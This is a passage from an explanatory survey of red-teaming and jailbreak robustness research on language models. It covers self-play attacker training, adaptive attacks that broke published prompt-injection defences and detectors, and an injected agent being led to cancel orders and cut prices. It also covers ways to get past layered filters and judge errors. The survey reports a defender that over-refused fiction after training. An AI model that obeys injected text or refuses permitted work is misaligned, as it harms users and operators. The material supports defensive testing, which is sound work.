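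| Test | Qwen 14B | Defender only | Self-play | Llama 8B | Defender only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, disguised | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
| WildGuardTest, disguised | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% | 23.7% | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| HarmBench, disguised | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% | 25.9% | 13.7% | 14.4% |
| "Do Anything Now" role-plays | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% | 54.0% | 23.0% | 23.9% |
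| Harmless XSTest questions answered | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% | 92.4% | 95.6% | 94.9% |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on the defender, with or without a live attacker. Self-play had a clear advantage on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the seeds, but little or none on the role-plays. Self-play also gave the defender 50% more training examples, which may explain some of its advantage.

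Attacks spread over several messages remained a serious problem. X-Teaming, in which one model plans a conversation and another carries it out, still succeeded on 62% to 80% of requests against the three trained Qwen models, compared with 76% to 88% before training. Self-RedTeam trains on single messages, and it helped more against single-message attacks such as PAIR, whose success rate on the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 21.8% to 10.8%.

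Self-play made the attacker's tactics more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, much like the questions about invisibility. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. A defender that learns to resist the most common tactic removes the reward for repeating it, which has a similar effect to a novelty bonus.

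Private reasoning mattered most for false refusals. Llama 3.1 8B answered 52.8% of harmless prompts written to look like attacks without private reasoning, 85.2% with it, and 93.6% with the extra fine-tuning as well. The version without private reasoning was harder to attack, but largely because it refused so much. Latent adversarial training led to even more false refusals in Liu and colleagues' tests, where a Llama model trained this way answered 0.4% of the XSTest questions.

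### GPT-Red and its opponents

Each Self-RedTeam run took a few hours on four GPUs. OpenAI has since trained an attacker called GPT-Red with about as much computation as it used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) calls this the largest published training run devoted to safety. OpenAI was already using an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to attack its Atlas browser agent in December 2025, according to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025).

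GPT-Red mainly learns prompt injection. To get enough realistic scenarios, OpenAI converted tasks it already used to train its models, such as searching the web, reading email, calling software tools and writing code. The attacker may alter one thing an outsider could plausibly control, such as a search result, the body of an email or an unimportant file. Its goal might be to make the defender leak private data, run untrusted code or delete a directory.

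In each round, the attacker can try drafts on the defender and see how it responds, then submits one final attack. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something off limits, and the attacker gets a reward of 0. Otherwise, the system inserts the attack and the defender continues its task. The attacker earns its reward if the defender does what the attack demanded. The defender has to resist the attack and also finish the user's task, so it can't do well by ignoring everything it reads.

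GPT-Red also trains on direct prompt injection, in which the attacker writes to the model directly instead of hiding text in a web page or email. These tasks extend Guo and colleagues' instruction-hierarchy tasks. Short programs check most of the answers, and the attackers learned to exploit their mistakes, as they can with a mistaken judge. For example, if the system prompt bans unusual symbols, an attacker can ask for an answer in Chinese, which can make the program report a violation even though it is doubtful that the model did anything wrong.

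In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many defenders, chosen partly because they resisted different kinds of attack. In one test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

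They also compared saved versions of the attacker and defender from different stages of one run. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones, even against old defenders. If the attacker had been cycling, as in the game with two patches, a later attacker would sometimes have done worse because it had switched to a trick that an old defender could stop. So there was little sign of cycling on the attacker's side, at least on the one task they tested.

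Self-play helped the defenders too. Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5 model against each of three attackers: a fixed one, a fixed one that could test its drafts, and one that learned through self-play. On direct injections held out from training, the model trained against the self-play attacker became robust fastest and ended up the most robust.

### How strong an attacker GPT-Red is

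OpenAI tested GPT-Red in a copy of a public prompt-injection competition, using scenarios and goals it had not been trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to the company's announcement (*GPT‑Red*, 2026).

Part of that difference comes from how the attackers worked. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human testers when it couldn't try out its attacks, and much better when it could test drafts on the defender. GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never consider.

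GPT-Red also succeeded against a real agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

### Resistance to GPT-Red and to other attackers

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red and then added its attacks to the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, which was not one of the opponents in GPT-Red's self-play. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had similarly supplied attacks for earlier models. The table gives results for GPT-5.6.

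| Attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| New attempts by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | under 4% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | about 4% |
| Held-out attacks and settings for indirect injection | 11% to just under 50% |
| Attacks written by people in the competition | 0% |

The 0.05% is impressive, but it measures resistance to the attacker that GPT-5.6 trained against. The fourth row is a harder test because it uses what OpenAI held out of training: GPT-Red's most successful attacks, one dataset from each area of use, and everything to do with coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of these attacks, depending on the test. Noise in the labels and rewards makes a perfect score impossible on some of these tests.

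Only the last row clearly tests a different attacker. One of the human attacks initially counted as a success, but a person who checked it found a grading mistake. These attacks came from a 2025 competition, before GPT-5.6 existed, so this is a static test and doesn't show how GPT-5.6 would do against people who adapt their attacks to it. It's also easier than the other tests, since people had succeeded in only 13% of scenarios even against GPT-5.1.

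OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on its hardest direct-injection benchmark as its best model from four months earlier. The two models differ in many ways, so training against GPT-Red's attacks may not account for all of the improvement. None of these tests included the filters and other safeguards around the model, which should make real attacks harder. OpenAI says the model kept its general abilities and did not become more robust by refusing legitimate requests, but its announcement gives no false refusal rate.

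These results are all for prompt injection. GPT-Red also trained on some jailbreaks, in which it tried to steer a conversation towards forbidden material, but Wallace and colleagues say it trained less on these, on attacks over several messages and on images. Jailbreaks are also harder to score automatically. OpenAI's team had to add filters to reject attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked for a translation. GPT-5.6's resistance to injections is therefore weak evidence that it resists jailbreaks.

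### CHASE and taking turns

CHASE, a method from June 2026, deals only with jailbreaks, and its attacker and defender take turns instead of learning at the same time. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, gave the attacker no examples of jailbreaks, so it had to find its own ways to rewrite a harmful request. Its reward is

R = S × I

where S measures how detailed and convincing the defender's answer is, and is 0 for a refusal, while I measures how well the answer fulfils the original request. Multiplying the two prevents a shortcut. If the attacker gets a fluent answer to a different, harmless question, S might be 0.9 and I only 0.1. The average of the two would be a respectable 0.5, but the product is 0.09.

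The defender, Llama 3.1 8B, then trained on the successful attacks. Reinforcement learning alone worked poorly because when the model complies with an attack every time, all its answers score 0 and there is no better answer to reinforce. After reinforcement learning, the defender refused only 48% of the attacks. Markasserithodi and colleagues then sampled many more answers, kept the best refusals and fine-tuned the model on those, along with answers to harmless prompts.

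They tested the defender on five attack methods that it had not trained on. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They trained a second defender in the same way, but on attacks from PAIR instead of CHASE. The table shows scores averaged over two sets of requests, and lower is better. PAP uses persuasion techniques.

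| Attack | Undefended | Trained on CHASE | Trained on PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

CHASE cut the average by 43.2% and PAIR training by 28.6%, but the defender trained on PAIR resisted PAIR very well and hardly improved against the other four attacks. Its score on those four fell by about 9%, while the CHASE defender's fell by about half. The two defenders differed only in the source of the attacks they trained on, so this is good evidence that a defender can resist the attacker it trained against without becoming much more robust in general.

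After three rounds of CHASE, the average had fallen by 76%. Scores on attacks not used in training improved in each round, so there was no sign of the cycle that alternating patches can cause, although three rounds is a short run. The attacker's own success rate rose from 51% to 76% over those rounds, but the quality of the answers it obtained dropped sharply. Judged by the success rate alone, the defence would have seemed to be getting worse.

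The training also made the defender much less useful. It wrongly refused none of 100 ordinary instructions, but it answered only 44.4% of the harmless XSTest questions, and 8% of those about violence in games and similar safe settings. It had learned to treat fiction and role-play, which its attacker used heavily, as signs of an attack. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this as a sensible trade-off because so many real jailbreaks use fictional settings, but it would be a poor one for a service whose users write stories. The defender's MT-Bench score also fell from 7.42 to 5.50, a much larger drop than R2D2's, with the largest losses in mathematics, science and the humanities.

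The experiment used only one defending model and tested it with a scoring system that had also supplied part of the training reward. Under a different scoring system, the defender resisted all the tested attacks developed on other models with PAIR and GCG, but older handwritten role-plays succeeded 27.8% of the time.

MART also alternates between training the attacker and the defender, but according to Markasserithodi and colleagues, its defender learns by imitating selected good answers rather than by reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues describe DuoGuard, in which the defender is a safety classifier, so this kind of training can also improve a filter around a model that nobody can retrain. They also mention a 2025 method that trains agents against a population of attackers to resist prompt injection, much as GPT-Red is trained against a population of defenders.

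## What tests against determined attackers show

Many of the lowest attack success rates reported for these defences come from static tests, which use a list of attacks collected beforehand. Static tests are easy to run, and anyone can repeat them on another model. But whoever compiled the list usually didn't know the defence, so the attacks don't exploit its particular weaknesses. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries something against the defence, looks at the result and adjusts. Real attackers can do the same whenever a service lets them try again.

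Static lists also tend to favour new models, because an attack usually gets onto a list by working on an older model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives this as the reason two earlier models refused less often in a static test, since attacker models had written the prompts to get past GPT models.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025; USENIX Security 2026), Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

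All the attacks follow the same cycle of proposing texts, scoring how well they work on the defended system, and using the best to write more. Nasr and colleagues ran this cycle with four kinds of attacker. The first used gradients, as GCG does, but the researchers considered this unreliable on text and tried it on only one defence. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which got five tries per session and 32 sessions per attack task. The third was an evolutionary search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising attempts and a second model rated the results, using up to 800 queries per task. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

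The table covers ten of the defences. For the three that rely on training, the static figures come from the defences' own papers. For the other seven, the static figures are the success rates of one fixed attack from AgentDojo on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the adaptive figures are the share of tasks on which the search found at least one successful attack.

| Defence | Approach | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
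|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text to be trusted | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| Circuit breakers | Training | 3.8% | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | under 2% | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% |
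| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares | 0% | 89% |

The other two defences also failed. RPO adds an optimised safety text to the prompt, and the reinforcement-learning attacker got past it 98% of the time. Data Sentinel hides a secret key in a test question and treats the input as safe if a model can still repeat the key. The attacker learned to pass this check while switching the target model to a different task. The model then did that task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

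MELON shows that a defence can depend on secrecy. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. On Llama 3.3 70B, the attack search succeeded on 76% of tasks without any information about MELON and on 95% when it included details of how MELON worked.

The two columns differ partly because the fixed attack got one try per task and the search got up to 800. But when the search succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries was 46 or fewer with every defence.

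Nasr and colleagues also set no tight limit on their attackers' computing power, and they gave the search access to each detector's confidence score, which a commercial service would normally keep private. They wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, so their results don't show what an attack would cost a criminal. Readers also can't use the figures to rank the defences, because the models, tasks and attackers varied. In the search tests, GPT-5 Mini resisted better than the other models. The search succeeded against it on 75% of tasks with no extra defence and on 47% with Spotlighting.

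They also left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. Most of the chosen attacks can't work against such designs, though these suit only some kinds of task. The results are therefore strong evidence against prompting, training and detection as these 12 defences used them, but provide little evidence about systems that limit what the agent can do.

### People against automated search

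The contestants beat all 40 challenges, though few of their attempts succeeded. In one challenge, they attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, and 11.1% of submissions worked without the MELON defense and 0.4% with it. MELON therefore stopped 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but contestants eventually got past it.

At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 challenges that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. This compares up to several hundred people with a single run of the search. Three people tried all 29 challenges. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Automated attackers have improved since then, and GPT-Red outperformed human testers in OpenAI's 2026 comparison.

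### What repetition does to a success rate

If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 0.05% of the time. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is 4.9% after 100 attempts, 39% after 1,000, and over 99% after 10,000. A program can send 1,000 messages quickly, so a developer who wants to stop persistent attackers needs either a far lower success rate or a way to limit how often people can try.

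Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It gives too high a figure when some requests are much harder to attack than others. Suppose 99 of 100 forbidden requests never succeed and the other succeeds 5% of the time. The average is still 0.05%, but after 1,000 attempts on each request the attacker has broken only that one, which is 1% of the requests instead of the 39% given by the formula.

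Test results for Claude Opus 4.6 show this effect. According to VentureBeat's account of the model's February 2026 system card, when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, about eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. Some scenarios in the test were probably easy to attack and others extremely hard. In a restricted coding environment, the same kind of attack failed in all 200 attempts.

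The formula gives too low a figure when attackers learn from their failures and improve their later attempts. The defender can also prevent later attempts, for example by suspending an account after several flagged messages.

### Attackers that remember

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much an attacker gains from having several rounds. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a defender model has a task, such as assessing a research paper or helping someone without revealing a stored password. In each "battle", an attacker model gets up to 15 rounds to make the defender break a rule, and a program checks the defender's output. The attacker remembers earlier rounds, while the defender starts a new conversation each round.

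Three models played both roles, with five battles for each scenario and pairing, or 945 in total. The rates are shares of battles.

| Defender | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have found all three models almost perfectly robust. The increase alone doesn't prove that the attackers learned anything, because 15 independent attempts, each with a 1.0% chance of success, would succeed at least once 14% of the time. Jain, Hartmann and Li therefore ran a separate comparison on three scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's answers won 13 of 36 battles, and attackers without that history won none of 36. Both groups had 15 attempts, so the difference in these scenarios came from the feedback.

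In another comparison, defenders did better when they remembered the conversation. An attacker won 57.4% of battles against defenders that started afresh and 31.5% against those that remembered. An attacker can usually open a new chat, so a service can't rely on this memory unless the service carries warning signs from one chat to the next.

Jain, Hartmann and Li also replayed 62 successful attack sequences without changes. The sequences worked in 67.2% of trials on the model they had originally beaten, but in only 11.8% on the other two models. A static test that uses only attacks that beat a different model could therefore show a much lower success rate even if the new model is just as easy to attack. The direction of transfer also mattered. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

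Results varied widely between scenarios, which the average rates don't show. When the researchers ran more battles on the password scenario, Opus lost 30 of 60, GPT-5.4 lost 6 and Gemini lost 3. In the scenario where an attacker forged a reviewer's authority to get a paper accepted, Gemini lost 26 of 60, GPT-5.4 lost 1 and Opus lost none. With an added paragraph instructing the defender to trust the original task over later text that contradicted it, the attacker's wins on six scenarios fell from 110 of 270 to 70. The paragraph stopped every attack in the two forged-authority scenarios but made no difference in the password scenario.

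The defenders in the main comparison had no working tools, and five battles per pairing is a small sample, so the benchmark is more useful for learning how to test models than for deciding which one to buy.

### Three Anthropic models compared

Deployed models improve in many respects from year to year, but their robustness can get worse. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. The main attacks were TAP, which adapts to the model's replies, and PAP, which rewrites each request once to make it persuasive, without feedback. Franco also attacked two of the models about 47,000 times each with fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates.

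The rates in the table are shares of attempts, with a whole TAP search counted as one attempt.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP and TAP combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| PAP, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
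| TAP, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

TAP succeeded 50 times as often as the fixed disguises against Opus 4.8 and more than 100 times as often against Fable 5. A static test with only the fixed disguises would have made both models look nearly impossible to jailbreak.

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was the least robust overall. Most of its decline from Fable 5 was in resisting simple persuasion. Against TAP, Fable 5's advantage came mainly from not replying to many prompts. An empty reply protects against a harmful request, but the study doesn't report how often the models failed to reply to harmless ones.

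Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after Fable 5 and used a newer attacker model, which weakens the comparison between them. A better attacker could explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it, because TAP's success on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1. Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. Anthropic has since released a newer model, Fable 5.2, in November 2026.

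### How the judge changes the result

In Franco's study, a fast scorer flagged answers that suggested an attack had worked, and five models from different companies then judged them. An attack counted as successful if at least four judges rated the answer harmful. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of the flagged answers harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20.0% harmful.

The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depended on how many judges had to agree that an attack had succeeded. If one judge's vote had been enough, the combined success rate would have been 10.39% for Opus 4.8 and 9.91% for Fable 5.1, making Opus less robust. If all five had been required to agree, the rates would have been 1.37% and 4.11%. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule.

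Simple judges can make much larger mistakes. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tried 250 prompts on each of seven small open models. One of their judges was a program that counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least 50 characters and contained no phrase from a list of refusals. It gave success rates of 16.8% for Llama 3 8B and 40.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, while a language model that read the answers gave 17.2% and 18.4%. The program's list contained only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals written with curly ones, which made up at least 49 of the 102 apparent successes against Llama 3.1.

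The language model's ratings are also uncertain, because Niloy and Rahaman have not yet properly checked them against human ratings. The language model rated 29.1% of the seven models' answers as at least partly harmful but only 2.6% as fully harmful, so the overall rate of harmful answers depends mostly on whether partly harmful answers count.

Judges can also miss harm. In a small sample that Franco read, about a fifth of the answers that the panel judged harmful started with a refusal or a warning and then provided the forbidden content anyway. A judge that checks only the opening of an answer would classify these answers as safe.

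Errors matter most when real successes are rare. If attacks truly succeed at a rate t, and the judge wrongly counts a share a of failures as successes and misses a share b of real successes, the measured rate is

t(1 − b) + (1 − t)a

Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge marks 2% of failures as successes and misses 10% of real successes. The measured success rate is then about 2.9%, and roughly two-thirds of the reported successes are mistakes. Repeated attempts make a false success more likely. If the judge's errors are independent, 100 failed attempts on one request have an 87% chance of producing at least one.

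When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their attacker got a high score from the judge by repeating a string many times, which didn't really test the defence. They therefore checked their successful attacks by hand. A static list of attacks can't exploit the judge in this way, so comparing static and adaptive success rates requires judging the adaptive attacks more carefully.

### Deployed models in 2026

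OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks that asked for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Half the prompts in the system card's static jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had not supplied any training data, so memorising one attacker's habits would not fully explain high scores on those tests.

OpenAI also used attackers that adjusted to Astra's answers over several messages. For each attack budget, the model passed only if it gave no harmful help in any attempt. Astra also did better than earlier models on this harder test, even though the attackers were unlike those in its training. The jailbreak tests in the card leave out classifiers and other production safeguards, so they measure only the model's own resistance.

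OpenAI's internal tests measured the share of prompt injection queries that a model resisted. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of direct ones. In an external test, the security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 contests. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

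These figures differ so much partly because they count different things. A failure rate of 0.21% per query would become 3.1% over 15 independent attempts. Gray Swan's attacks may also have been harder to resist. Both models came out after the contests, so comparing the two models is reasonably fair, but the attacks were fixed and nobody had adapted them to Astra.

Anthropic's recent results are mixed. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, though its overall resistance to attacks on agents was similar to that of earlier Claude models. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models and did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Safety instructions in Claude.ai's system prompt improved its answers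 in both cases.

These tests covered the model with and without its usual instructions, but a user's protection can depend even more on the safeguards around the model. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the Fable version has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology so that the company can offer it to everyone. A jailbreak rate for one version therefore may not apply to the other.

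Government testers have attacked complete systems, including their safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in agent tasks spread over several messages. UK AISI had earlier sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some describing universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's monitoring systems. OpenAI used the reports to improve its classifiers, correct how it enforced its rules and fix its products.

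In July 2026, Cisco researchers got past safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five messages, Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*.

The evidence shows that defenses have improved but still have weaknesses. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that success rates for prompt injection had been falling, and the later figures for Astra continue that trend. However, an expert with weeks to work and feedback from the system is much harder to stop than the average attack in these tests.

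### When layers multiply protection

Because no single defence holds up against every attacker, developers combine several, a strategy known as defence in depth. The benefit depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. For a model with an output filter, the probability that an attack gets through is

P(model complies) × P(filter misses the answer, given that the model complied)

Suppose the model complies with 10% of attacks and the filter misses 10% of attacks. If the two kinds of failure are independent, only 1% of attacks get through both. But if the disguises that work on the model usually work on the filter too, the filter might miss 80% of the attacks the model complies with. Then 8% of all attacks get through, and the filter adds very little, even though it still catches 90% of attacks when tested alone.

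Layers of defense are more likely to fail together when they use the same input, were trained on the same examples or rely on the same clue. For instance, a model and a detector that both check for obviously malicious language can miss the same politely worded prompt injection. Anthropic's probe, which uses the model's internal activations, worked well together with its text classifier.

Adaptive attackers can make this problem worse by searching for inputs that defeat all the layers at once. Nasr and colleagues tested Meta SecAlign alone and with PIGuard in front of it:

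| | Meta SecAlign | With PIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the fixed attack worked | 5% | 0% |
| Tasks on which the search succeeded | 96% | 64% |
| Median queries before a success | 37 | 93 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 73% | 38% |

The search still broke nearly two-thirds of the tasks when the combination was in place, though it needed more queries. Testing with only the fixed attack would suggest that the combination is secure. PromptGuard helped much less, leaving the search's success rate at 95%.

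If two unrelated layers each let through one attack in 100, an attacker who has to guess a way past both at once needs about 10,000 attempts on average. The extra attempts also give a service that counts flags per user more chances to notice the attacker. If the service reveals which layer blocked each attempt, the attacker may be able to get past each layer separately, with about 100 attempts for each, and then combine the solutions. A service can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocks the attempt.

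In the test of Claude Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, extra safeguards reduced attackers' success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. One would expect a much larger reduction from a safeguard that independently blocked most attacks and never let an attacker learn from the blocks.

Each layer also adds false refusals. Two filters that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests will together block up to 2%. The effect can be much greater for agents, which have to get through many steps to finish a task. Adding PIGuard roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the Meta SecAlign agent completed.

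## Why attacks nobody has seen remain hard to stop

Developers can train and test a defence only on attacks that a person or program has already produced. The defence may still stop an unfamiliar attack, depending partly on how that attack differs from earlier ones.

### New wording, new techniques and new channels

Suppose a homework chatbot has learned to refuse pupils who ask for finished solutions written as a play. A pupil who asks for a radio script instead is using new wording for a known trick. A pupil who submits a deliberately wrong solution and asks the chatbot to correct every line is using a new technique, and one who sends a photo of a worksheet with the request written on it is using a new channel.

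Defences generalise best to new wordings of known attacks. In the rapid-response experiments, a filter trained on imitations of known attacks also stopped most altered versions. But attackers who can keep trying can still succeed by rewording, as TAP did against recent Anthropic models.

Results against new techniques vary much more. Hawkins and colleagues tested a classifier on attack strategies withheld from its training, and it caught most examples of each. In the CHASE experiments, the defender trained on PAIR's attacks hardly improved against four other methods. Anthropic's first practical classifiers did well against techniques missing from their training data, but they covered only chemical weapons.

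There is least evidence on how well defenses handle attacks that arrive through new channels. GPT-5.6 did much worse against prompt injections held out of its training, including all those involving coding agents, than against attacks like those it had trained on. That test mixed new settings with unusually strong attacks, so it doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the channel.

The boundaries between these categories are blurred. Rando and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed standard for calling an attack on a language model novel. Combinations of known techniques are especially hard to classify. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the hypothesis that attacks a model resists individually can succeed when combined, because safety training never covered the combination. Training against every combination quickly becomes impractical,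 since 20 known techniques make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three.

### Abilities that go beyond safety training

The best-known explanation for jailbreaks comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes that safety training fails in two ways. One is mismatched generalisation, in which the model learns an ability from its pretraining data, such as reading an encoding, that the much smaller set of safety examples never used. The model understands a harmful request in that form and answers it because it hasn't learned to refuse such requests.

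Developers train a chat model to continue text naturally, follow instructions and refuse forbidden requests, but these objectives can compete. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean ignoring a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in a very unlikely way. The model may then comply even though it has learned to refuse that kind of request.

Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design attacks and tried them on 32 forbidden requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, so only the disguises were new to the developers. The table gives the share of requests that drew an answer on the forbidden topic. People read and labelled the answers but did not grade how useful they were.

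| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Dictating an agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Dictating a neutral greeting instead | 6% | 0% |
| Ruling out the usual words of refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Encouraging those words instead | 0% | 0% |
| Encoding the request and the answer | 34% | 38% |
| A popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| The most effective combination | 94% | 84% |
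| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The neutral greeting and the reversed rules are controls that add about as much text as the real attacks but create little or no conflict with refusing. The reversed rules never worked, and the greeting worked on only 6% of requests against GPT-4, close to the 3% for plain requests. This is good evidence for competing objectives, at least on GPT-4.

The evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from comparing models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, gave a forbidden answer to only 3% of encoded requests, because it usually couldn't make sense of them. GPT-4 could read the encoding, which made it vulnerable. The role-play prompt worked better against the smaller model, succeeding on 97% of requests, compared with 75% against GPT-4. A more capable model can therefore be better at resisting old attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

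Claude v1.3 shows the limits of training against one technique. It resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, and even refused a harmless request presented the same way. But for every forbidden request, at least one other attack worked.

These models are long out of date, and later results weaken one of the paper's conclusions. Wei and colleagues argue that competing objectives are inherent in how developers train chat models, partly because reinforcement learning penalises the model for drifting from its original version. The penalty does create a trade-off, but developers can keep it small by reducing the penalty's weight. Among newer models, the attack that Xu and colleagues used to force particular opening words almost always worked on some and never on others. Developers can evidently remove much of a particular conflict once they know about it.

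Mismatched generalisation is harder to remove because every new ability may need its own safety training. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of jailbreaks on models that accept images, attributes those attacks to the same two weaknesses. But neither explanation is fully established. Wei and colleagues could not examine the training data of the closed models they tested, and according to *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the specific reasons for these failures are still not understood well enough.

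### How much data robustness needs

Another explanation is that developers don't have enough examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied this in a simple mathematical model. Each input is a list of d numbers from one of two classes. In one class, each number has a typical value such as +1 or −1, and in the other the signs are reversed. Every number also has random noise added, with standard deviation σ.

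When d = 10,000 and σ = 5, a classifier can learn from a single labelled example by using the example's numbers as weights. To classify a new input, it multiplies each number by the matching weight, adds the products and reads the class from the sign of the total. The total averages 10,000 in the direction of the correct class, and noise almost never flips its sign.

An attacker who can shift every number by 0.25 does much better than random noise, because the attacker can choose shifts that all push the total the same way. The weights are noisy too, with an average size of about 4, so the attacker can change the total by about 10,200, which reverses roughly half of the answers. If the classifier averages 100 examples instead, most of the noise in the weights cancels out and the average size of the weights falls to about 1. The same attack then changes the total by about 2,500, and the classifier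 resists it.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can avoid this cost in their model. When one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, the number needed for robustness grows roughly as

ε² √d

where ε is the largest shift the attacker can make. They found a similar pattern in real photographs. A network trained on CIFAR10 learned to classify its training images almost perfectly under attack, but managed only 47% on new images.

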